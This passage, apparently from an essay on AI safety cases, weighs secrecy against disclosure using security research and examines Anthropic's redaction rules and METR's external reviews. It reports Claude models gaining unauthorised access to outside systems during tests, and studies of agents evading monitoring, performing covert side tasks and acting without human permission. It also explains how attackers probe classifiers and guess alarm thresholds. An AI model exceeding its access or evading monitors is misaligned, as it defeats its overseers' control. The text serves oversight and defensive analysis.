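Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, applied the same reasoning to software and hardware flaws generally. They argued that hiding a flaw makes people less likely to fix it and criminals more likely to exploit it. Hackers gain status by sharing what they find, so knowledge of a flaw spreads quickly among them. If security professionals keep quiet, most defenders may be the last to hear. Their example is break-ins through the domain name system, the internet's address book. Attackers knew about the problem long before most defenders did, which probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

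Bellovin and Bush accept one kind of secrecy, the short early warning that coordinated disclosure gives the manufacturer. How long that warning should last is a separate dispute. Their text is only a few pages long and relies on experience rather than data. They wrote it as a personal draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired without becoming a standard.

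AI companies could harm other defenders in the same way. If one company finds that its classifier misses requests in rare languages and says nothing, its competitors may not think to check theirs. The blog post *On closed-door AI safety research*, which its author calls speculative in places, collects mixed reports on whether leading companies keep some safety research to themselves. One OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its work on extreme risks, while a former employee described resistance to publishing research that drew attention to them. The author worries that companies will duplicate each other's work, or release models that a competitor's unpublished technique would have made safer. However, the author would still withhold details of successful jailbreaks on capable models already in use.

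Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask more broadly what AI researchers can learn from computer security. They concede that a developer who builds in every good protection and then hides the design may well make an attacker's job harder. But they reject secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and because, in their view, closed development leads to weaker systems over time. Schneier (2003) made a similar complaint about false security in *Internet Shield*.

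Security engineers write threat models that list both what a system protects against and what it doesn't. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers are much less thorough about the gaps. They recommend a description complete enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the system covers it. Such a description would be very useful to both reviewers of a safety case and attackers. A developer who follows Kerckhoffs accepts the risk of helping attackers, assuming they will find the gaps anyway.

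Hall and colleagues also defend inviting outsiders to look for flaws. A company can do this and still keep some details secret. Cryptographers, for example, test a cipher in public even when the companies that use it keep the rest of their systems secret. An AI company could likewise publish its general method for building classifiers and keep its own classifier's settings private. The benefit depends on outsiders looking, and Hall and colleagues warn that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws.

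Their main historical example is anonymised data. Organisations used to publish records with the names removed, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, until researchers showed that they could identify some of the people. Critics had raised doubts much earlier, but organisations became more careful only after they saw working attacks. Researchers went on to develop differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published results reveal about any one person. The example supports opening safety claims to scrutiny and publishing the attacks that refute them. It also shows that release is permanent, because nobody could take back the records.

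The comparison with security does not always hold, as Hall and colleagues acknowledge. Developers train and test AI systems with numerical scores that stand in for what they really want, and once people know which score counts, they game it. Publishing the score can therefore make the system less useful, yet a reviewer who cannot see it lacks crucial information. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research, though fraud detection looks like one, and the critic from the advertising industry used it to argue for secrecy. Hall and colleagues also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security, because flaws in both are hard to fix. Bellovin and Bush, by contrast, assumed that a manufacturer who hears about a flaw can repair it.

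### What could serve as the key

Kerckhoffs told designers to plan as if the enemy knew the system, but they can still keep it secret as an extra layer of protection. The slogan "no security through obscurity" can easily be read as banning this secrecy. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a researcher who promoted the slogan in the early 1990s accepts some of the blame for spreading it, and traces it to the narrower point that a cipher is poor if its strength depends on a secret algorithm.

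A developer can find out whether its safety case depends on secrecy by testing its safeguards twice, once with testers who know nothing about them and once with testers who have read the full design. Suppose the case can tolerate 5% of dangerous requests getting through. If the uninformed testers get 1% through and the informed testers get 4% through, the case holds without secrecy, which is then an extra layer of protection. If the informed testers instead get 30% through, the case depends on secrecy. Formal models of disclosure describe more exactly when the gap between the two results matters.

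In such a test of a cipher, the informed testers would know everything except the key. What to withhold is less clear when testing a classifier. Its behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers that were learned from examples rather than picked from a list of equally likely alternatives, so a developer cannot count the possibilities as Shannon did. Attackers can also learn about the classifier by probing it, much as the Radboud group learned about the card's cipher by watching a reader respond.

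The principle is easiest to apply to protecting model weights, where ordinary keys and passwords already exist. A company can reveal that two employees must approve any copy of the weights, as long as a thief who reads this still cannot obtain their credentials.

A company could retrain the classifier every few weeks and treat each version as a new key. But a new cipher key is unrelated to the old one, whereas a classifier retrained on mostly the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes. The company can measure how many carry over by trying the attacks that beat the old version on the new one. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that an army could not count on during a long campaign. So a company that relies on frequent retraining should be able to show reviewers that it keeps to its schedule.

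Secret test questions are closer to a real key, because a developer can replace them if they leak. The developer can publish its method for writing them, along with old examples, and keep only the current set private. A model trained on the current questions might pass without being safe, so hiding them protects the test's accuracy. It does not stop an attacker from misusing the model.

Alarm thresholds are easy to change, but they are also easy to guess. In the invented safety case from earlier, an account is sent to an investigator after three blocked requests within 24 hours. An attacker who knows only that the cutoff is between 1 and 16 has 16 possibilities to test, the same number as for a 4-bit key. He can test them by opening several accounts and sending requests that get blocked until the company reacts.

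Randomness would make this safeguard stronger. Suppose the company gives each account a new cutoff every day, chosen at random from one to five. The average cutoff is still three, but two blocked requests in a day, which never set off the alarm under the fixed rule, now have a 40% chance of doing so. One blocked request a day has a 20% chance each day, or 67% over five days (1 − 0.8⁵). The company could publish this rule in full, because its strength comes from random choices that the attacker cannot see. Card issuers do something similar when they give every card its own keys, so that a thief who learns one card's keys cannot use them on another. Radboud University (2008) described this practice in its statement on the Mifare Classic.

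The random rule burdens innocent users, because it would send one in five of those who trigger a single block in a day to an investigator. An attacker with hundreds of accounts might also accept losing some of them. Still, the example shows that a developer can sometimes redesign a safeguard so that only a small, replaceable part has to stay secret.

### Secrecy that buys time

Some people conclude that if a safety case no longer holds once an attacker reads it, it was never a good one. Its conclusion depended on the assumption that nobody would find out how the safeguards worked. If Shannon was right that designers should expect attackers to learn how their systems work, that assumption will eventually be false, and the developer should at least have stated it so that reviewers could ask for evidence.

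Defenders of secrecy can reply that an imperfect safeguard may still delay attackers for long enough to be useful. If hiding a weakness delays them for six months and the developer fixes it in five, the weakness is gone before they can exploit it. Kerckhoffs answered an early version of this argument. Some military authorities held that wartime orders needed to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough, especially if the army could change the key. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the relieving army, and that an enemy who breaks one message can instantly read every other message written with the same key.

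Both replies apply to AI. If a classifier lets through instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions stay dangerous long after the company has replaced the classifier. A jailbreak that works on one account may also work on all of them until the company notices. AI companies do have an advantage over NXP, which could not update a billion cards in people's pockets. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a classifier for every user at once, but it loses this advantage if it lets people download the weights.

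The Mifare Classic is evidence for both sides. As far as outsiders know, secrecy protected the card for 14 years, although a thief who had broken the cipher earlier would have had little reason to announce it. In slides for a security conference, Nohl (2008) concluded that obscurity adds security "only in the short-run" and that the lack of peer review does harm later. NXP kept selling cards with the same flaws during those years, so far more of them needed replacing when the secret came out.

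A developer who relies on a delay should therefore defend it in the safety case like any other claim, with evidence for how long the secret will last, a way to detect a leak, and a date for fixing the weakness. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues already requires a new case once progress in prompts and tools has used up the safety margin. A developer could set a similar expiry date for a safeguard that depends on secrecy, and publish that date without describing the weakness.

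## The case for a redacted public version and a full version for reviewers

If a developer announces a deadline for fixing a weakness without describing the weakness, the public has to trust that somebody competent has seen the details. Supporters of the third position on publication want outside reviewers to read those details and tell the public whether they matter. Anthropic has written detailed rules for this arrangement. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has read unpublished material behind several of Anthropic's reports, which gives some evidence of how well the arrangement works.

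### What Anthropic may leave out

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum and lists four grounds for making them:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts
- intellectual property, including trade secrets, technical details of models and training, and other confidential business information
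- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

Public safety is the only reason for redaction that depends on the argument that publication helps attackers. Intellectual property covers almost anything the company would not want a competitor to read, and Anthropic says it may also redact for other reasons.

The July version also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report. Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. The wording of a notice affects how much it helps an attacker. In the invented weapons case, an attacker who read "the classifier misses [redacted] of dangerous requests in rare languages" would learn to try rare languages. The notice "one sentence on classifier performance removed for public safety" would reveal less, and readers would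 still know that something had been removed.

Anthropic produces more than two versions of each report, because it does not show everything to all of its own staff.

| Reader | What Anthropic removes |
|---|---|
| The public | Material covered by the grounds above |
| All staff with ordinary clearance | As little as possible |
| At least 200 employees | Nothing |
| External reviewers | Only what the law forbids it to share, or what it must hold back to keep its legal rights |

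Before July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the full version. Anthropic changed this because some information may be both important for assessing risk and too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

Anthropic has less freedom to redact what external reviewers see. It says it will not withhold a passage from them merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. It may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section has at least one external reader. Dividing the report limits what any one reviewer could leak but makes some errors harder to catch. For example, a reviewer who reads only the section on the security of the weights will not notice if another section contradicts it.

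California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets but not other confidential business information, so its grounds for redaction are narrower than Anthropic's. Developers must keep the full text, but they have no general duty to show it to anyone who could check their trade secret claims.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety protocols to protect public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information, and the privacy of employees and customers. State officials could request the protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

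Companies sign the European Union's Code of Practice voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their full safety framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. All three texts let companies hide commercial secrets, but they differ mainly in whether an official can read what was removed.

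### When an outsider must read the full version

Anthropic requires itself to get an external review only when a report meets two conditions. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration looks likely.

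The second condition is that the report is "significantly redacted". This means the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so readers of the public version alone could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. In the invented case, removing the miss rate of one in twelve would probably count, because the conclusion might depend on it, but removing the alarm threshold of three blocked requests probably would not, since a reader could still follow the argument.

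Even then, Anthropic would not have to bring in an outside reviewer, because the hypothetical chatbot is dangerous because of what it knows about biology and has not automated AI research. Under the policy, a company report on biological weapons could omit its most important evidence without any required outside review. This is a serious gap, since the public safety argument for redaction is strongest for biological weapons.

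The first condition had not come into play by the summer of 2026 either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In July it had clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. As a side effect, compulsory review may start later.

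The chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from the board) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Employees who read the full version can also raise concerns. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of any report and must approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of changes to the policy.

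The reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. As well as commenting on the report's reasoning, they answer four questions about its redactions:

1. What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Does the reviewer agree with the reasons given in public?
3. Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
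4. Does any redaction bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

The fourth question is the most useful to someone who can see only the public version. A reviewer can answer it without revealing the missing text, for example by writing "I think the monitoring is weaker than the company claims, and one of my reasons is in a passage you cannot read". But it covers only points where the reviewer disagrees. A redaction could also hide the best evidence for a claim the reviewer accepts, and the public would need to know that too.

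The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive has already approved the report and any release plans that depend on it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but does not yet promise this. It calls the process an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

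### What METR found behind the redactions

METR first answered the four questions in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. Anthropic (2025) had given all the text it redacted to METR and to an internal team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and asked both to comment on the redactions. The redactions covered how the company filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, and that publishing the missing details would have done little for safety or even harmed it.

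The review still changed what the public could read. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence so that readers would know how the company had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between an older model and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods), and gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR agreed that the estimate itself should stay private. It also told readers that this was the only redacted material that affected its assessment, which they could not have learned from the redactions alone.

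Anthropic revised the report's arguments too. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final problems were new, so the company had dealt with more than 11 of the original ones.

Anthropic made five redactions in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, found the labels mostly accurate. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The reviewers would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". They judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving public understanding of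 the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence their conclusions.

Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason for most of its cuts to the February report, so METR found little sign that it had passed off commercial secrets as dangerous information. Critics of redaction suspect companies of doing this, and some of the lobbying over SB 53 suggested they might. METR's finding supports a different complaint, that most of what the public could not read was hidden for the company's benefit and had little to do with attackers. Readers lost little only because the hidden passages were not important to the argument. If a commercial secret were essential to a safety claim, the policy would still let Anthropic withhold it from the public, and a reviewer could object but not overrule the company.

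This is thin evidence from two reports about sabotage by the model itself, both by a company that volunteered for review. METR's later review of another Anthropic report did not cover the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so none of these reviews tested the redactions with the strongest safety argument. The commercial pressure may also grow. Anthropic has filed the paperwork required to sell shares to the public, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and investors will read future reports too.

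### Evidence that was never in the report

The five redactions were a small part of what METR learned in private. It asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its mind in one direction or the other. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic manual check of those. This and other details persuaded METR to downgrade a problem from significant to minor. METR also learned that a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

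None of this had been redacted, because Anthropic never included it in the report. METR did not review whether the company was right to leave each item out. Unlike a redaction, an omission comes with no notice that something is missing, so a company that wanted to hide a problem would do better to omit it from the full version than to redact it. A reviewer who only read documents would miss it. The private questions were probably more valuable than access to the five passages.

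METR's next review shows this more clearly. It examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained no redactions. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

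The company had already disclosed elsewhere that five of the sixteen people first gave a different answer, and that it then contacted them to clarify. METR learned privately that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people gave the reassuring answer and one gave none. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review.

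Much of the survey's weakness came from its wording, which METR could see only because Anthropic shared the questions. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which may have nudged them towards lower answers.

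METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would have demanded much more information and might have rejected the company's conclusion. This matters to readers of safety cases because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion about one model and may fail for the next.

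A public version that included the survey's questions would have let any statistician make most of these criticisms, and the wording seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon or steal a model. The episode therefore supports fuller publication as well as private review. METR began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished reviews on 27 April, and for more than two months the public had only the company's summary.

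### An incident missing from the August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, contained at least one redaction that did seem to matter. The company had given its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misaligned models misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model reviewed the section in 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed the review in the report.

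According to The Next Web, the review called the section candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms. Part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked in. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that the review called among the most informative about whether the company's models were aligned. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, which leaves the redaction unchanged.

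It is hard to know how much weight to give this review. Claude is Anthropic's own product, a conflict of interest the review acknowledged in its opening lines, and 24 minutes is a short time to judge a company's records. But a reviewer with access to internal messages can find omissions that a reader of the report would miss. Anthropic could easily have left the criticism out, and publishing it gave outsiders a specific question to ask.

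They cannot answer the question themselves. Anthropic may have had a good reason to hide the whole incident, perhaps that even an outline would reveal how its monitoring works. An outside reviewer could have read the passage and said whether a safe summary was possible, as METR had done with the evidence on Opus 4. The Trust could have requested such a review but did not. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that it should do so next time at the latest. He was impressed by how much alarming material Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily, but only on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

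### How freely a reviewer can disagree

When METR wrote its reviews in the spring of 2026, Anthropic could veto their publication or remove confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement. In March, METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed in scale and training from the previous model. In May there were no redactions, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate.

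This counts in Anthropic's favour, but METR also agreed that the risk was very low. Nobody knows whether the company would have let METR publish a finding that a model on sale was unsafe. Even an unused veto can influence a review if the reviewer softens a sentence in advance. The agreement reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that it was conducting each review, so people could have asked why if no review had appeared.

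METR had more editorial freedom, but less of this visibility, in a pilot with four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in a joint public report. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

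However, METR had given every participant the option to leave silently before it approved any information for release. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would have covered only four, and readers would have had no way of knowing about the others. METR gives no indication that this happened. But a company with something to hide has more reason to leave than one with good results, so the option could make the industry look safer than it is. METR could fix this by naming every participant on the first day.

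The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any mention. Readers of the pilot report therefore learned less about what was missing than Anthropic now promises in its policy to tell readers of its own reports.

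METR openly said that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful reviewer might drop weak claims anyway, but the missing comparisons are a bigger loss because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

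Anthropic's rules on independence deal mainly with money and personal ties. They also exclude teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but few organisations are that dependent. METR relies on the companies for access to models and documents that only they can provide, and a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. A reviewer with a legal right of access would not have this problem. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because signatories to the Code must give it their full reports even if they disliked its last assessment.

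Anthropic has since given up some of its control. In October 2026, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported an agreement that will give six METR employees access similar to what the company's own risk assessment team has. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic cannot prevent this. The company can ask for redactions only in narrow categories it has defined in advance. Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with METR except user data, legal matters and model architecture.

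The exception for architecture could cause trouble if Anthropic reads it broadly. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment in 2025 concerned growth in effective compute and the differences between two models, and a company could describe some of that information as architecture. Anthropic has also approached other reviewers, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It plans to sort reviewers into three tiers, and some will still need its permission to publish.

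### Problems the developer has not found

Even an unredacted report contains only what the developer knows. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic's February report did not mention that the company's biological weapons classifiers were not running on its contractors' traffic, because the company had not considered that traffic a source of risk. Reviewers could not have found this gap by reading the redacted passages.

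External review can help with this kind of failure when it makes the developer look again. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the AI agent it had used to search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. When they scanned the missing set, they found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

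The company found the incident itself while preparing to be checked by METR. A public report would not have had this effect, because the company would not have collected 141,000 transcripts for one. The discovery also shows how limited METR's review of Opus 4.6 had been. METR studied the model's potential for sabotage in February and March, after the January incident but before the company had found it.

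A developer's voluntary disclosures can also leave outsiders unsure whether they have heard everything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions the company had not fully answered. One was whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and it turned out that there had been others.

### The risk that reviewers leak

A few reviewers add little to the risk of a leak when many employees already have access to the report. If each of 200 employees has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18.1%. Adding six reviewers with the same 0.1% chance raises this to about 18.6%. A company worried about leaks would reduce the risk far more by showing the report to fewer of its own staff, as Anthropic did in July.

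That calculation assumes that outsiders are as careful as employees and that the danger comes from individuals who decide to talk. A thief might also break into the reviewer's computers, which may be less secure than the developer's. Outside organisations do pose a risk. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, according to The Next Web. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. They took no model weights, but the route had stayed open for several weeks.

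Reviewers of a safety case do not need that kind of access to the company's systems, and they do not always need their own copy of the most sensitive pages. For its spring reviews, METR used a small team and discussed the material with Anthropic in a shared messaging channel. A developer could require reviewers to read the current alarm thresholds or a list of unfixed weaknesses on the developer's machines and take away only their notes. This would slow the review, but a thief who broke into the reviewer's office would find much less.

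## Whether knowing a safeguard helps an attacker defeat it

A leaked page from a safety case does damage only if it lets a reader do something they couldn't do before. Supporters of secrecy say it does, because people evade detection once they know what signs give them away, while supporters of openness say the reader would have found out anyway. Each claim is true of some safeguards. Three models from security research help determine which claim applies to a given safeguard, and Anthropic has measured how long skilled people take to get past one kind of AI safeguard.

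### Defences that attackers can test

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) tried to explain how soldiers, who rely on secrecy, and computer scientists, who distrust it, might both be right. Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, used the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but the next will walk around it if he saw the fall or if the first man climbed out and told him.

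The value of hiding the pit therefore depends on how many times attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they can share it with each other. Swire sums these up as how closely each attack resembles a first attack. Attacks on a firewall, which screens the messages entering a computer network, bear little resemblance to first attacks. Anyone in the world can send it thousands of probes with almost no effort, see which get through, and post the answer online. Hidden traps are of little use against such attackers, so the owner needs a firewall that works against people who understand it.

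Swire also argues that if the defender has patched everything he can and a flaw remains, describing the flaw informs attackers without improving the defense. At times in the history of cryptography, for example, the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers produced, so openness would not have helped the codemakers.

Surveillance is an exception to the rule that attackers learn about a safeguard by attacking repeatedly. A trespasser discovers a pit by falling into it, but he can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing unless the owner publishes the picture, in which case he may work out the camera's location from the angle. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. It made the leak of the telegram appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using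 the broken code. A developer that publishes an account of what its monitoring caught similarly risks revealing how the monitoring works.

Swire developed the draft into an article in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the article classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The decision is easy when a disclosure helps one side much more than the other. Disclosing the location of a minefield helps the attacker, while disclosing the design of a widely used cipher mostly helps the people who test and adopt it. Disclosing a known weakness in a classifier is a hard case because it could help both sides a great deal. To decide whether to publish it, a developer needs some idea of how much it would help each side.

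### Why openness might help both sides equally

In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under ideal conditions, whether outsiders can read a program's code makes no difference to its security.

He started from a finding about software reliability. Testers find the most common faults first, so each further hour of testing turns up less. If the developer fixes each fault as soon as it appears, then after *t* hours of testing the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly

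*K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. After 1,000 hours, faults that show up more often than once in 1,000 hours have mostly gone, and the rarer ones that remain cause the failures. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate. For an attacker, a "failure" is a flaw that he can exploit.

Now suppose the developer closes the system, and that people without the design take λ times as long to find a flaw.

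1. In the open system, attackers find flaws at the rate *K*/*t*.
2. If closing the system slowed only the attackers, their rate would fall to *K*/λ*t*.
3. But it also slows the testers, so their *t* hours achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours did before. Someone who had the design would now find flaws at the rate *K* ÷ (*t*/λ), or λ*K*/*t*.
4. The attacker doesn't have the design and is λ times slower than that. His rate is λ*K*/*t* ÷ λ, which is *K*/*t* again.

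If *K* is 10, *t* is 10,000 hours and λ is 5 (invented figures), an attacker finds a flaw in the open system about every 1,000 hours. In the closed system, testers have done the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of testing, so enough flaws remain for an informed attacker to find one every 200 hours. An uninformed attacker takes five times as long, or 1,000 hours.

The third step is the doubtful one for AI, because it assumes that nearly all the testers cannot see the design. Anderson defended this assumption for commercial software. A company might have dozens of employees test a product with access to the code, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the code and soon do more testing than the employees did. An AI developer's own staff may do a much larger share of the testing that leads to fixes.

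A small extension of Anderson's model shows how much the insiders' share of testing matters. If insiders with the design do *a* hours of testing and outsiders do *b* hours, attackers find flaws at the rate *K*/(*a* + *b*) when the system is open and *K*/(λ*a* + *b*) when it is closed. With λ at 5, closing the system cuts the attackers' rate to a third if insiders do half the testing, but by only about 4% if they do 1% of it. Publication may attract more outside testers, but when insiders do half the testing, it would have to multiply outsiders' hours by five to offset the advantage of secrecy. A developer that wants to justify secrecy on these grounds should therefore be able to show that its own testing is extensive.

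Anderson's result assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent, that people find them at random and that developers fix them immediately. He never claimed that real systems were evenly balanced. His later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, compares the result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same amount of money. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it shows economists where to look for the reasons.

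Developers often don't fix security flaws immediately. IBM used to repair faults in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. These delays help attackers once a flaw is disclosed, although Anderson also found that companies may do little unless they expect disclosure.

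Flaws are also often related. The security processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs had existed for some 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had taken an interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Supporters of secrecy can point out that the processors worked while they were obscure, though supporters of openness can reply that banks spent those years depending on technology that could not withstand scrutiny. Jailbreaks are probably related similarly, since one gap in a classifier's training data can let through many different requests. Describing one jailbreak may lead attackers to the rest, but a single round of retraining may also block them all.

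Rare flaws are a problem for defenders whether or not they publish. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each appearing once in a billion hours of use. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand, so the chance that he has found the one the attacker uses is about 0.1%. If jailbreaks are like this, a developer gains little by inviting the public to report them individually, and would do better to look for defences that each stop many of them.

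### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Researchers first argued seriously about this in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in case people used it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied that attackers would soon build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out that the critics had borrowed these arguments from computer security without checking whether they applied to AI.

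Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers and defenders would know without a publication and what they could do with it. A publication gives attackers little if they would have worked out its contents themselves, or if they can't understand or apply them. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if a good fix exists and they can afford to distribute it. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, building owners had no cheap fix, because they would have had to replace their lock systems by hand.

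Some defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system, can help attackers, and a safety case contains a good deal of this kind of knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

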